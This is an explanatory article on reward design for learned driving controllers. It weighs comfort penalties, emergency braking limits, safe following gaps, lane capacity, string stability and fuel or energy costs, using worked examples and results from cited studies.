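On a slippery road, gentler steering can be safer. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, tested a learned steering policy on a full-size Changan saloon at about 15 m/s. The road had a friction coefficient of about 0.3, so the tyres could provide at most 2.9 m/s² of acceleration in any direction, which is below nuPlan's comfort limits for both braking and cornering. Steering harder there can make the car slide without getting it around the obstacle any sooner.

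A second network helped train the policy by estimating whether the car was heading for a collision or a loss of control. Jiang and colleagues trained that network on more than 300 avoidance runs by professional drivers. The policy avoided the obstacle and recovered in all ten simulated runs. A version based only on the current danger also avoided every collision but completed the manoeuvre in only seven runs.

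On the real car, the researchers compared the policy with a conventional planner and controller. The policy's largest steering angle was 5.0 degrees, versus 11.3 for the conventional system, and its highest turning rate was 15.5 degrees a second, versus 32.1. It also stayed farther from both the obstacle and loss of control. The published comparison covers one scenario with a stationary obstacle, so it doesn't establish a crash rate.

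### Penalties, limits and smoother policies

Like enforcing limits, penalising harsh motion in the reward can make a learned controller smoother. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) does this in its comfort mode by subtracting the square of the jerk.

Squaring the jerk penalises sudden braking heavily. Suppose a car builds up to 6 m/s² of braking and the reward is calculated ten times a second. Building up over 3 seconds gives a jerk of 2 m/s³ and penalties totalling 120, while doing so in half a second gives 12 m/s³ and 720. But at 20 m/s, the slower build-up adds about 23 metres to the stopping distance. The policy will brake faster only if this reduces the expected loss from a crash by more than the extra 600 points.

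A penalty can also leave emergency braking almost unaffected. The Tartu policies' reward deducts up to 0.01 points for each 0.1-second step with acceleration above 3 m/s², and up to 2.4 points for a crash at 50 km/h. At those maximum values, one second of hard braking loses 0.1 points, so it raises the expected reward if it reduces the chance of the crash by more than about 4 percentage points. The penalty per step is no larger for braking at 8 m/s² than at 3.1 m/s², so it doesn't discourage full braking once the car has crossed the threshold.

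*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for progress by a comfort factor. If the factor is 0.5 during harsh braking on a 1 km route worth 100 points, a car that takes 25 metres to stop loses 1.25 points. A collision halfway along the route would end the drive and lose the car the remaining 50 points, plus a 1-point penalty. The policy can therefore break the comfort limit to prevent a crash.

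The CaRL reward includes comfort, although it has been described as having no comfort term. The smooth ride of the policy trained with it on Bench2Drive is therefore not evidence that comfort emerges without an incentive. Jaeger and colleagues also warn that the ride might be uncomfortable in a real car, since they set wide comfort limits in CARLA, where they had no human data for the simulated vehicle.

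Changing one part of a reward can have unexpected effects on comfort. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that they could set to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. The aggressive setting caused the most collisions, and the other two had similarly low rates. But the cautious setting was less comfortable than the normal one. In that setting, the policy kept slowing down to obey a low speed limit and adjusting its speed to maintain a large gap.

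A third approach is to regularise the policy, which means adding a smoothness term to the formula that adjusts the network during training:

training loss + λ × (current action − previous action)²

Training minimises this total, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. Unlike a jerk penalty in the reward, the smoothing term applies directly to the network's outputs and doesn't depend on how the car responds to them. Chen and colleagues point out that both penalties change what training optimises, need tuning for each task and don't guarantee a smooth sequence of actions.

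The term can also interfere with learning if the policy has not yet learned how to do the task. For this reason, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) gradually increase the term's strength in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method greatly reduced oscillation in simulated and physical control tasks without lowering performance.

Another option is to penalise changes in the rate of change. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) includes such a penalty. It is zero when braking rises in equal steps, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s², but large when braking alternates between 0 and 1 m/s². This is useful in an emergency, when a controller needs to increase its braking quickly without oscillating.

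The clearest evidence that smoothing can reduce collisions comes from Liang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control*. They trained policies in the CARLA simulator with help from a human expert, then tested them on overtaking two slower cars in a narrow lane. The original policy collided in 75% of drives and left the road in the rest. Adding a smoothness term reduced collisions to 40% of drives.

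The full method also held each action for three steps and trained the critic to predict the results of holding it. With all three changes, every drive succeeded. The critic change alone reduced collisions to 10%, so better learning probably contributed to the improvement, along with smoother commands.

With two other smoothing methods, the car collided in 95% and 100% of drives. But by the paper's measure, their steering was no smoother than the original policy's, so these collisions don't show that smoothness is dangerous.

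Liang and colleagues also tested emergency braking at 60 km/h for a pedestrian. Every policy avoided the collision. The full method did so with about half the jerk of the original and a slightly higher average time to collision, so smoother control didn't reduce safety in this demanding stop.

Holding actions can still delay a controller's response to sudden changes. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a controller that holds each action for three steps may wait 0.2 seconds before responding to a new danger. At 20 m/s, the car travels 4 metres in that time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed holding period may work poorly when conditions change abruptly, and suggest varying its length.

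### Separate limits for normal driving and emergencies

A car could use strict comfort limits in ordinary driving and looser ones when a collision is likely. Rothenhäusler and colleagues kept the same comfort profile throughout each test, though they note that engineers can choose a looser one. Their adaptive method already recalculates the allowed actions ten times a second, so changing the profile during a drive should be technically simple.

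Even a fixed list of actions can treat braking differently from acceleration. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses Gigaflow's longitudinal jerk options of −15, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³, so braking can build up almost four times as fast as acceleration. At −15 m/s³, a car reaches 6 m/s² of braking in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds at −4 m/s³. From 20 m/s, this shortens the stopping distance by more than 10 metres. The reward also penalises harsh acceleration and jerk, which discourages the policy from using the strongest braking option routinely.

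Distelzweig and colleagues tested a more complete separation. A rule-based planner called PDM generates 15 possible paths and scores their safety, progress and comfort. If every path scores zero, a policy trained by PPO takes over. The software then predicts what would happen over the next second under several of the policy's preferred actions and chooses one.

The table compares this hybrid with its two parts. Val14 contains ordinary nuPlan scenes, while interPlan adds more difficult situations. Higher scores are better.

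| Planner | Val14, collision avoidance | Val14, comfort | interPlan, collision avoidance | interPlan, comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 97.90 | 94.72 | 91.25 | 93.75 |
| PPO policy | 91.46 | 39.18 | 90.00 | 11.25 |
| Hybrid | 98.39 | 91.95 | 97.50 | 88.75 |

The PPO policy was the least comfortable of the three and the worst at avoiding collisions. But using it only when PDM had no acceptable path improved safety, particularly in the difficult scenes, and reduced comfort modestly. Some of these switches to PPO happened outside emergencies, because PDM's paths can also score zero when they make no progress.

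A designer could instead base the switch on the braking needed to avoid a collision. The UN regulation's threshold for an imminent collision risk is 5 m/s². In the opening example, the braking needed by the car 40 metres from the queue has just reached that level. Switching slightly earlier would leave some time for the brakes to build up force.

If the policy can use wider emergency limits without penalty, it could follow other cars closely, brake late and rely on those limits at every stop. The adaptive policy's frequent use of the aggressive range suggests this is a realistic concern. A penalty for entering emergency mode would discourage this behavior, provided that the penalty is small compared with the one for a crash.

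Allowing harder braking also makes false alarms more dangerous. If the sensors mistake a shadow for an obstacle, gentle limits keep the braking mild, whereas an emergency stop at 8 m/s² could cause the driver behind to crash into the car.

The emergency limits also have to match the road, because an emergency swerve that works on a dry test track may spin the car on a wet road. A limit of 8 m/s² is useful on dry asphalt, but the tyres in Jiang and colleagues' test could provide only 2.9 m/s². *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* points out that standard scenario tests don't check whether a single manoeuvre remains acceptable as friction and the car's initial motion vary.

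## Why does fitting more traffic on a road leave less room to brake?

A car that brakes gently needs more space in front of it, which other cars could use. Efficiency can be measured by throughput, the number of vehicles that pass a point on the road per hour; by average speed, the total distance driven divided by the total driving time; or by delay, the extra time a trip takes compared with the same trip on an empty road. These measures don't always improve together. Naidja and colleagues, for example, score efficiency by travel time, which doesn't account for how many other cars the road can carry.

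### The safe gap and the capacity of a lane

Suppose every car in a lane travels at speed v and has length L, with a space gap s in front of it. Each car then takes up s + L metres of road, and 3600 × v metres of traffic pass a fixed point every hour, so

throughput = 3600 × v / (s + L)

A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 30 m/s with 2-second gaps between them carries 1,660 vehicles an hour. With 1-second gaps, it carries 3,090.

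To find the shortest safe gap, suppose the car ahead suddenly brakes to a stop at a rate b₁. The following car responds after ρ seconds and brakes at b₂. The car ahead covers v²/2b₁ metres before stopping, while the follower covers vρ + v²/2b₂. If the follower brakes no harder than the car ahead, it avoids a collision when

s ≥ vρ + v²/2b₂ − v²/2b₁

This is a simplified form of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that define careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their full formula covers cars travelling at different speeds and assumes that the follower may accelerate until it responds.

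When both cars travel at 30 m/s, the follower responds in 0.5 seconds and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², a follower that can brake at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres. If it can brake at only 3 m/s², the middle term doubles and it needs 108.75 metres. The table adds two variations.

| Follower's braking | Speed | Safe gap | Time gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
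| 6 m/s² | 30 m/s | 33.75 m | 1.1 s | 2,790 |
| 6 m/s², building up at 4 m/s³ | 30 m/s | 55.7 m | 1.9 s | 1,780 |
| 3 m/s² | 30 m/s | 108.75 m | 3.6 s | 950 |
| 3 m/s² | 10 m/s | 15.4 m | 1.5 s | 1,760 |

Halving the braking limit therefore cuts the traffic the lane can carry by about two-thirds. If cars with the lower limit kept the 33.75-metre gap, the lane would still carry 2,790 vehicles an hour, but a follower would hit the braking car ahead at a closing speed of about 18.5 m/s.

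Much of this conflict disappears if the comfort limit applies only to ordinary driving. A car that normally brakes at up to 3 m/s² but can reach 6 m/s² in an emergency needs only the 33.75-metre gap. However, its passengers must endure a hard stop whenever the car ahead makes one.

The second row uses a braking profile from *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) that limits jerk as well as braking. The car takes 1.5 seconds to reach its full braking of 6 m/s², which alone adds 22 metres to the gap.

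The last row shows that slower traffic can make up for gentle braking. Lowering the speed from 30 to 10 m/s nearly doubles the throughput, because stopping distances shrink faster than speed does. But a 10 km trip then takes 16.7 minutes instead of 5.6.

### What the rule assumes

Under RSS, a car whose gap falls below the safe distance must respond within ρ seconds and brake at b₂ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than b₁ and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave formal proofs for versions of the distance rule, including one for cars driving towards each other.

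The guarantee depends on the assumed braking rates and response times. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry, it stops in far less distance than its brakes would need. Guarding against this would mean assuming that every car ahead could stop instantly. The gap in the 6 m/s² example would then grow to 90 metres, and throughput would fall to 1,140 vehicles an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, since they determine both the risk and the flow of traffic.

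In ordinary driving, gaps are often shorter than the safe gap in the example. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reports that human drivers typically keep time gaps of 1 to 2 seconds. The international standard for adaptive cruise control (ACC) covers settings from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. At 30 m/s, a 0.8-second gap is 24 metres, almost 10 metres too short even for the car that brakes at 6 m/s². That gap is enough for the small speed changes that make up most driving, but not for the worst case that RSS covers.

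### Learned controllers and lane capacity

In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (March 2026) examined how a lane's capacity changes as learned controllers replace human drivers. They trained a speed-only controller to follow cars recorded on the I-80 motorway near San Francisco. It could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 4 m/s².

The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

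- a penalty for a time to collision below a threshold
- a penalty for jerk
- a reward for keeping close to a desired gap, which is a fixed standstill distance plus speed × a set time gap
- a penalty for speeding
- a reward for distance travelled per unit of fuel

A collision replaced these terms with a separate penalty of 50, multiplied by its own weight.

The gap term is meant to promote traffic efficiency, but it doesn't measure throughput. It is a lognormal curve that peaks at the desired gap, and with the paper's settings it equals exp(−½ (ln(gap / desired gap))²). A car at half the desired gap therefore earns 79% of the maximum, the same as a car at twice the desired gap. If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed, the time-to-collision penalty is zero in both cases, so the reward penalizes following too closely no more than leaving too much room.

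For the capacity test, Kumar and colleagues put copies of the controller in a single simulated lane, each following the car ahead. Simulated human drivers used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. The first five rows of the table vary the share of learned cars, and the rest vary the time gap those cars are set to keep.

| Learned cars | Set time gaps | Capacity (vehicles per hour) |
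|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 s | 1,596 |
| 25% | 1.5 s | 1,609 |
| 50% | 1.5 s | 1,614 |
| 75% | 1.5 s | 1,632 |
| 100% | 1.5 s | 1,716 |
| 100% | 60% at 1 s, 20% each at 1.5 and 2 s | 1,773 |
| 100% | 60% at 1.5 s, 20% each at 1 and 2 s | 1,683 |
| 100% | About a third each at 1, 1.5 and 2 s | 1,632 |
| 100% | 60% at 2 s, 20% each at 1 and 1.5 s | 1,508 |

Replacing every simulated human driver with the trained controller raised road capacity by 7.5%, and more than two-thirds of that gain came from replacing the last quarter of the drivers. The differences when only a small share had been replaced are small enough to be chance, particularly because all the simulated traffic followed a single lead-car trajectory.

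Kumar and colleagues attribute the gain to smoother following, with less unnecessary acceleration and braking. The time-gap setting stayed at 1.5 seconds, but the actual gaps shrank. At capacity, the average time between the fronts of successive cars fell from 2.26 to 2.10 seconds, while traffic kept moving at about 35 km/h. The human-model cars probably let the gap stretch further beyond the setting than the learned cars did.

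Part of that stretching may be built into the human model. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, give its steady gap as

(standstill distance + v × set time gap) / √(1 − (v / desired speed)^δ)

where δ is usually 4. The gap therefore exceeds the setting, especially near the desired speed. At 35 km/h with a desired speed of 90 km/h, however, the excess is only about 1%, so it explains little of the 7.5% gain.

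The time-gap settings affected capacity more than automation did. Moving from mostly 2-second to mostly 1-second gaps raised capacity by 265 vehicles an hour, while replacing all the human-model cars with learned ones raised it by 120. Mixing the gap settings lowered capacity, from 1,716 vehicles an hour when every learned car used 1.5 seconds to 1,632 when the settings were spread evenly around that average.

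Kumar and colleagues conclude that capacity rose "without compromising safety", but they report no collision counts or times to collision for any of these traffic mixes. The controller's braking limit is a reason to doubt this conclusion. If a car ahead braked from 25 m/s at 8 m/s², a follower limited to 4 m/s² would need a gap of 39 metres to avoid hitting it, even if it responded instantly, and 52 metres with a half-second delay. A 1.5-second gap at that speed is 37.5 metres plus the standstill distance.

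*EnduRL* (2023) shows the conflict more directly because it compares controllers trained for different aims. Controllers rewarded for safety and stability usually kept longer time gaps and accelerated more gently, and they had the best safety results at every share of traffic tested. They reduced the deceleration needed to avoid a crash by up to 66% compared with the Intelligent Driver Model. Controllers rewarded for efficiency usually kept shorter gaps and accelerated harder. In one set of tests, they raised throughput by 29% when they made up 5% of the traffic and by 54% when they made up 60%.

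Lyu and colleagues fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to millions of four-second recordings of human-driven cars and automated cars already on the road. The automated cars kept longer time gaps than the human drivers at 10 m/s and shorter ones at 20 and 30 m/s. More automation therefore reduced the estimated flow in slow traffic, where extra capacity would be most useful. The high-speed comparison is less certain because many of the fast automated drives were on motorways, so the difference may partly reflect the type of road.

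### Faster responses and communication

A shorter response time can improve both safety and throughput. At 30 m/s, every tenth of a second of response time adds 3 metres to the safe gap. For the follower that brakes at 6 m/s², cutting the response time from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds raises the safe throughput from 1,570 to 2,790 vehicles an hour.

However, automated systems can still be slow to respond. Korbmacher and colleagues describe track tests in Sweden in which commercial cruise control took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond. With a 2-second response, the same lane could safely carry only 1,290 vehicles an hour. They attribute the slow responses to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride.

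Cars that communicate can respond to each other's braking sooner. In one test that Korbmacher and colleagues review, a wireless link allowed time gaps of 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for ordinary adaptive cruise control. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites an estimate of about 4,000 vehicles an hour per lane if every car communicates. The same work found that ordinary adaptive cruise control would make little difference to capacity at the gaps drivers choose.

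The benefit depends on connected cars following each other. If they make up 20% of randomly mixed traffic, only 4% of following pairs consist of two connected cars, compared with 81% if they make up 90%. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (Zhong, Lee and Zhao, 2021) therefore simulated a lane reserved for connected cars. These cars kept 0.6 seconds behind another connected car when the link worked and 1.2 seconds otherwise, while human drivers kept 1.4 seconds. Flow was highest, at 3,400 vehicles an hour per lane, with one reserved lane and a 90% share of connected cars.

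Communication between cars shortens the follower's response time but doesn't make its brakes stronger. At 30 m/s, a 0.6-second gap is 18 metres. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², the follower needs 18.75 metres more to stop, even if it responds instantly. The cars could remove this difference by agreeing on a common braking limit. If both braked at 6 m/s² and the follower responded after 0.1 seconds, a gap of 3 metres would in theory be enough.

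### Disturbances along a line of cars

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance, such as a brief slowdown, shrinks as it passes from each car to the one behind. In an unstable line, each driver or controller brakes a little harder than the one in front. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) points out that the growing speed changes can shrink the gaps between cars, so instability can reduce both throughput and safety.

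Korbmacher and colleagues use a simple model to show what stability requires:

acceleration = (space gap / T − v) / τ

T is the desired time gap, and τ sets how gradually the car corrects its speed. The line is string stable only if T is at least 2τ. If τ is 0.5 seconds, a car travelling 1 m/s too fast for its gap brakes at 2 m/s², and the time gap must be at least 1 second. Raising τ to 1 second reduces the braking to a gentler 1 m/s² but raises the minimum gap to 2 seconds. At 30 m/s, the longer gap cuts the lane's throughput from 3,090 to 1,660 vehicles an hour.

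A better controller can reduce this trade-off. If the gentler car also adds half the speed difference between itself and the car ahead to its acceleration, it can follow at a time gap of 1 second instead of 2 and still meet the general stability condition.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven cars with commercial adaptive cruise control over more than 1,200 miles for *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), and all seven were string unstable at every setting tested. In a line of eight vehicles, a slowdown of 6 mph (2.7 m/s) grew to 19 mph (8.5 m/s), and the last car slowed below the minimum speed at which its cruise control worked. In some of the longer lines they simulated, the gap between two cars fell to zero.

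Learned controllers can do better, at least in simulation. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), five learned cars followed an erratic leader, and the last of them had the steadiest acceleration. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following* (Shi, Ai and colleagues, 2022) also gave each controller information about the car behind it. The resulting policy improved on a human driving policy in time gaps, average speed, jerk, time to collision and string stability, so improving one of these measures doesn't always worsen another when the original driving is poor.

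*Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ₂ Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves string stability for a controller with a learned component. The proof requires limits on how strongly the learned part can amplify its inputs.

String stability alone doesn't make a short gap safe, because it concerns small disturbances rather than the sudden stop that the RSS gap covers. In the simple model, a car with τ = 0.3 seconds and a time gap of 0.6 seconds meets the stability condition, but at 30 m/s its gap is too short for an emergency stop if the car ahead has better brakes.

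Increasing a road's capacity can also make traffic less stable. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, grouping automated cars generally raised the flow at 20 and 30 m/s, but it also put more cars with similar responses in a row, which strengthened disturbances. Among simulated lines of 100 cars with many grouped automated cars at 10 m/s, the worst 5% amplified a disturbance by a factor of about 3.5 or more.

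### Too much caution

A long gap can absorb a stop-and-go wave, but it also gives other drivers room to cut in. Suppose a 5-metre car moves into the middle of the 108.75-metre gap that the gentle follower needs. The follower is then only 52 metres behind it. By driving 2 m/s slower than the traffic, the follower can restore the gap in 28 seconds. Until then, it cannot stop safely if the new car brakes hard. Each cut-in delays the follower by only about 2 seconds.

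Cut-ins are a problem in practice. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test in which seven cars with adaptive cruise control travelled almost 500 km on public roads. Aggressive lane changes by human drivers made it hard to keep the seven cars together. The test didn't compare long gaps with short ones, so it doesn't show how many cut-ins a shorter gap would have prevented.

The evidence that caution causes rear-end crashes is weaker. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that automatic emergency braking, which reaches 1.5 g (14.7 m/s²) in some systems, might cause the car behind to crash into the braking car. They propose braking earlier and more gently, but give no crash data on this danger. They also cite a finding that cars with collision warnings and emergency braking have 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries, so their concern is strongest when the car brakes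 for a false alarm.

Automated vehicles that keep short gaps may lead nearby human drivers to follow more closely too. Zhong and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment in which people drove alongside lines of automated trucks. Next to trucks with 0.3-second gaps, people followed the car ahead more closely than next to trucks with 1.4-second gaps, and spent more time less than a second behind it. They had to rely on their own reactions, without the wireless link that let the trucks brake almost together.

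## What does a fuel reward do to the driving of a single vehicle?

A fuel reward deducts points for the petrol or electricity a vehicle uses. It discourages high speed, because air resistance grows with the square of speed. It also discourages braking, because regaining the lost speed uses more fuel. Driving more slowly is usually safer. Braking less can make driving safer if the controller avoids the need to brake, or more dangerous if it only delays braking.

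### Measuring fuel and energy

A simulator needs a fuel figure for every step of a drive. Carpio, Almatrudi and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data*, describe a formula that requires only the speed v, the acceleration a and the road's slope θ:

fuel per second = C(v) + P(v) × a + Q(v) × a² + Z(v) × θ

C, P, Q and Z depend on speed and differ between types of vehicle. The a² term applies only when the car is speeding up. At low speed, the formula never gives less than a minimum fuel rate. At higher speeds, it gives zero once the car slows hard enough, because engines then cut off their fuel.

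Because of this cut-off, braking harder uses no extra fuel at the time. The car burns the extra fuel later, when it speeds up again, and discounting makes that fuel count for less. With the Xiaomi controller's discount factor, fuel burned ten seconds after the braking counts about 60% as much as fuel burned immediately.

Carpio and colleagues checked the formula against a Toyota RAV4 on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. The error in total fuel was 0.57% for a motorway test and 2.5% for a mixed one, but 14.07% for a test with hard acceleration, where the detailed vehicle model behind the formula underestimated fuel use. Training on such underestimates would penalize a controller too little for aggressive driving.

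On-road consumption is fuel used divided by distance. It includes the effects of everything the formula leaves out, such as wind and a cold engine, which makes it hard to compare two controllers. Even in the laboratory, the RAV4's engine took about 200 seconds to warm up, which was one reason the researchers used only one of their two runs of each test.

For electric vehicles, researchers often calculate energy from the force at the wheels:

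force = mass × acceleration + air resistance + rolling resistance + the pull of any slope

The energy used is the force multiplied by the distance covered. When the vehicle brakes, the force can become negative, and the energy used then depends on how much the motor can return to the battery.

### The price of a stop

A 1,500 kg car travelling at 20 m/s has 300 kJ of kinetic energy. If it brakes to a stop, the engine must supply that energy again to regain its speed. At 25% efficiency, this takes 1.2 MJ of fuel, or about 0.035 litres of petrol. If petrol costs €1.70 a litre, the stop costs 6 cents in fuel.

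An electric car recovers part of its kinetic energy through regenerative braking, in which the motor works as a generator. If the car loses 20% of the energy on the way into the battery and another 20% on the way out, stopping and regaining speed uses 135 kJ from the battery, compared with 375 kJ if it recovered nothing. At €0.50 per kilowatt-hour, the 135 kJ costs 1.9 cents.

Braking is worthwhile when the reduction in crash risk, multiplied by the cost of a crash, exceeds the cost of the stop. The table gives the smallest reduction in risk that justifies a full stop from 20 m/s.

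| Cost of a crash | Petrol car | Electric car |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 53,000 |
| €20,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| €10 million | 1 in 170 million | 1 in 530 million |

These figures support an argument by Knox and colleagues. They acknowledge that a fuel penalty could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but expect a "*correctly weighted*" fuel cost to have a negligible effect on collisions, because avoiding a crash is worth so much more than the fuel. With a realistic crash cost, 6 cents should almost never affect whether a car brakes for a danger it has recognised. The stop also delays the car by about 8 seconds, but this adds only 3.5 cents if an hour is worth €15.

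However, the argument depends on the weights. If a car meets one such decision per kilometre and always accepts a 1 in 17,000 risk of crashing to save the fuel, it will crash about every 17,000 km, more than four times as often as the sober teenager in Knox and colleagues' comparison. A crash cost of €1,000 is therefore too low, although it is thousands of times the cost of the fuel. Designers also tend to scale up small terms until they visibly affect the driving. If they multiply the fuel cost by 100, the reward favours braking to avoid a €20,000 crash only when braking reduces the risk by at least 1 in 3,300.

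The cost of a stop also grows with the vehicle's mass. A 40-tonne electric truck travelling at 22 m/s has 9.7 MJ of kinetic energy. If its battery losses are the same as the car's, a stop costs about 60 cents.

Regenerative braking recovers more energy when the car brakes early and gently. In the example car, braking from 20 m/s initially produces 60 kW at 2 m/s² and 240 kW at 8 m/s². If the motor can absorb only 80 kW, the friction brakes turn about 44% of the energy from the harder stop into heat. A controller can therefore save electricity by slowing earlier, which also leaves more room for error.

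### Eco cruise control

*Hybrid PPO–DQN for Multi-Objective Adaptive Cruise Control in Eco-Driving* (Lee and Kim, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of rewards with and without fuel terms. Lee and Kim trained two simulated cruise-control systems under the same conditions but with different rewards. Both rewards penalised errors in the gap, differences in speed from the car ahead, acceleration, jerk and use of a safety shield. One, the eco reward, also penalised carbon dioxide, throttle use and air resistance.

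| Measure | Eco | Non-eco |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (g/s) | 3.14 | 5.49 |
| Standard deviation of jerk (m/s³) | 0.179 | 0.040 |

Emissions fell by 43%. The safety measure, the share of time that the gap and relative speed stayed within set bounds, hardly changed. Both systems met the strict bounds in only 18.5% to 18.8% of steps and the loose bounds, which are deliberately easy to meet, in almost 99%. Lee and Kim give no collision count or shortest gap, so these averages could hide a few dangerous approaches.

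The emissions figure is also hard to interpret because it is measured per second. A car that drives 43% slower and emits 43% less per second emits the same amount per kilometre, and the paper reports neither speed nor distance.

The ride became less smooth under the eco reward, with jerk varying 4.5 times as much. Lee and Kim describe the eco system's jerk as stable, partly because its average was close to zero, but a car that alternates between positive and negative jerk can also average zero.

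*Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives better evidence that an electric car can save energy while avoiding crashes. Li, Li and colleagues trained a policy to choose speeds and lane changes on a simulated three-lane motorway. Its reward deducted 10,000 points for a collision and added points for improving the car's average distance per unit of energy. They compared this policy with a rule-based controller and a policy trained without the energy term, running 10,000 drives of 200 seconds at each traffic density.

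In mixed traffic, the energy-aware policy had the lowest collision rate of the policies that could change lanes and used the least energy of the three controllers. With 30 other vehicles on the road, it averaged about 20.5 m/s, while the rule-based controller averaged 24.5 m/s and changed lanes more often. Slowing down in dense traffic reduced air resistance and the incentive for risky lane changes.

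The energy term may not fully explain the lower collision rate. Li and colleagues also gave the policy the car's speed and battery charge as inputs, which multiplied the number of possible situations by nine. When a situation had come up fewer than 40 times in training, a cautious policy that never changed lanes took over. This probably happened more often with so many more situations, which could have lowered the collision rate by itself.

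The energy term also loses weight relative to the collision penalty during every trip. It rewards changes in the average since the start of the drive, so the same burst of acceleration affects the reward less as the drive goes on, while the collision penalty stays the same.

### Trucks that pay for time and electricity

Driving a commercial truck slowly saves electricity but means paying the driver for more time. *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic* (Pathare, 2026), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, brings together two studies that include both costs in the reward, measured in euros.

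*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024) simulated a 40-tonne electric truck on a 2.2 km stretch of motorway with 15 cars. The policy chose a time gap of 1, 2 or 3 seconds, changed the truck's target speed or changed lanes, and conventional software carried out the choice. Electricity cost €0.50 per kilowatt-hour and the driver €50 an hour. Each collision, near collision or departure from the road cost €1,000, based on the part of an insurance claim that the owner pays.

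The researchers trained the policy in three stages, starting with the safety penalties and wages, then adding electricity, and finally adding payment for reaching the destination. They then repeated the training with wages and electricity divided by the distance covered in each step. The last column below is calculated from their average distances and crash percentages.

| Reward | Average speed | Reached destination | Crashed or left road | Distance per crash or departure |
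|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 11.4 m/s | 44.8% | 13.5% | 9.4 km |
| Wages and electricity | 3.8 m/s | 10.4% | 8.8% | 9.5 km |
| Wages, electricity and payment | 3.0 m/s | 7.2% | 9.6% | 7.7 km |
| Wages per metre | 12.3 m/s | 57.5% | 8.3% | 19 km |
| Wages and electricity per metre | 10.4 m/s | 49.2% | 4.5% | 31 km |
| The same, with payment | 14.2 m/s | 73.5% | 2.9% | 62 km |

Adding the cost of electricity to the original reward cut the share of drives that ended in a crash or departure by about a third. But the truck also covered a third less distance, so the rate of crashes and departures per kilometre barely changed. The rate did fall when the reward counted costs per metre, though some of that improvement may be due to the extra training the policy received in the second stage.

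When the truck slowed to 3.8 m/s, its average operating cost rose from €4.93 to €6.38 per drive, because the extra wages far exceeded the electricity saved. Discounting probably contributed to the slowdown. At a steady 22 m/s, the trip takes 100 seconds and costs €2.31, while standing still until the 500-second limit costs €6.94 in wages. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per second, those costs become €1.47 and €1.38. Standing still is therefore cheaper after discounting when the reward includes electricity. If the reward included only wages, driving would be cheaper, at €0.88.

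A sensible fuel price can therefore lead to bad driving by affecting training, a problem that Knox and colleagues' argument doesn't cover. When Pathare and colleagues instead multiplied the reward for arriving by 36, the truck averaged 18.2 m/s and reached its destination in 98.8% of drives. It crashed or left the road in 0.8% of drives, or about once every 270 km. The resulting policy was one of their fastest and by far the safest per kilometre of those trained on operating costs.

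The published energy formula also makes braking free because it omits battery losses. A full stop from 22 m/s returns €1.34 of electricity, and regaining the speed uses the same amount. The fuel reward therefore discouraged speed, and the experiments show little about whether a truck would brake too late if the reward included the real cost of a stop, 60 cents.

The second study, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026), keeps safety, time and energy as separate scores. As with Gigaflow, the operator can change the weight given to each score without retraining the network, for example when wages or electricity prices change.

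On an empty, flat road, the cheapest steady speed follows from

speed³ = wage per second / (electricity price per joule × drag coefficient × frontal area × air density)

With the study's values, the formula gives a speed of 24 m/s. Doubling the electricity price would lower it to 19 m/s. The formula does not include crash risk, so any safety benefit from the lower speed is a by-product of the prices.

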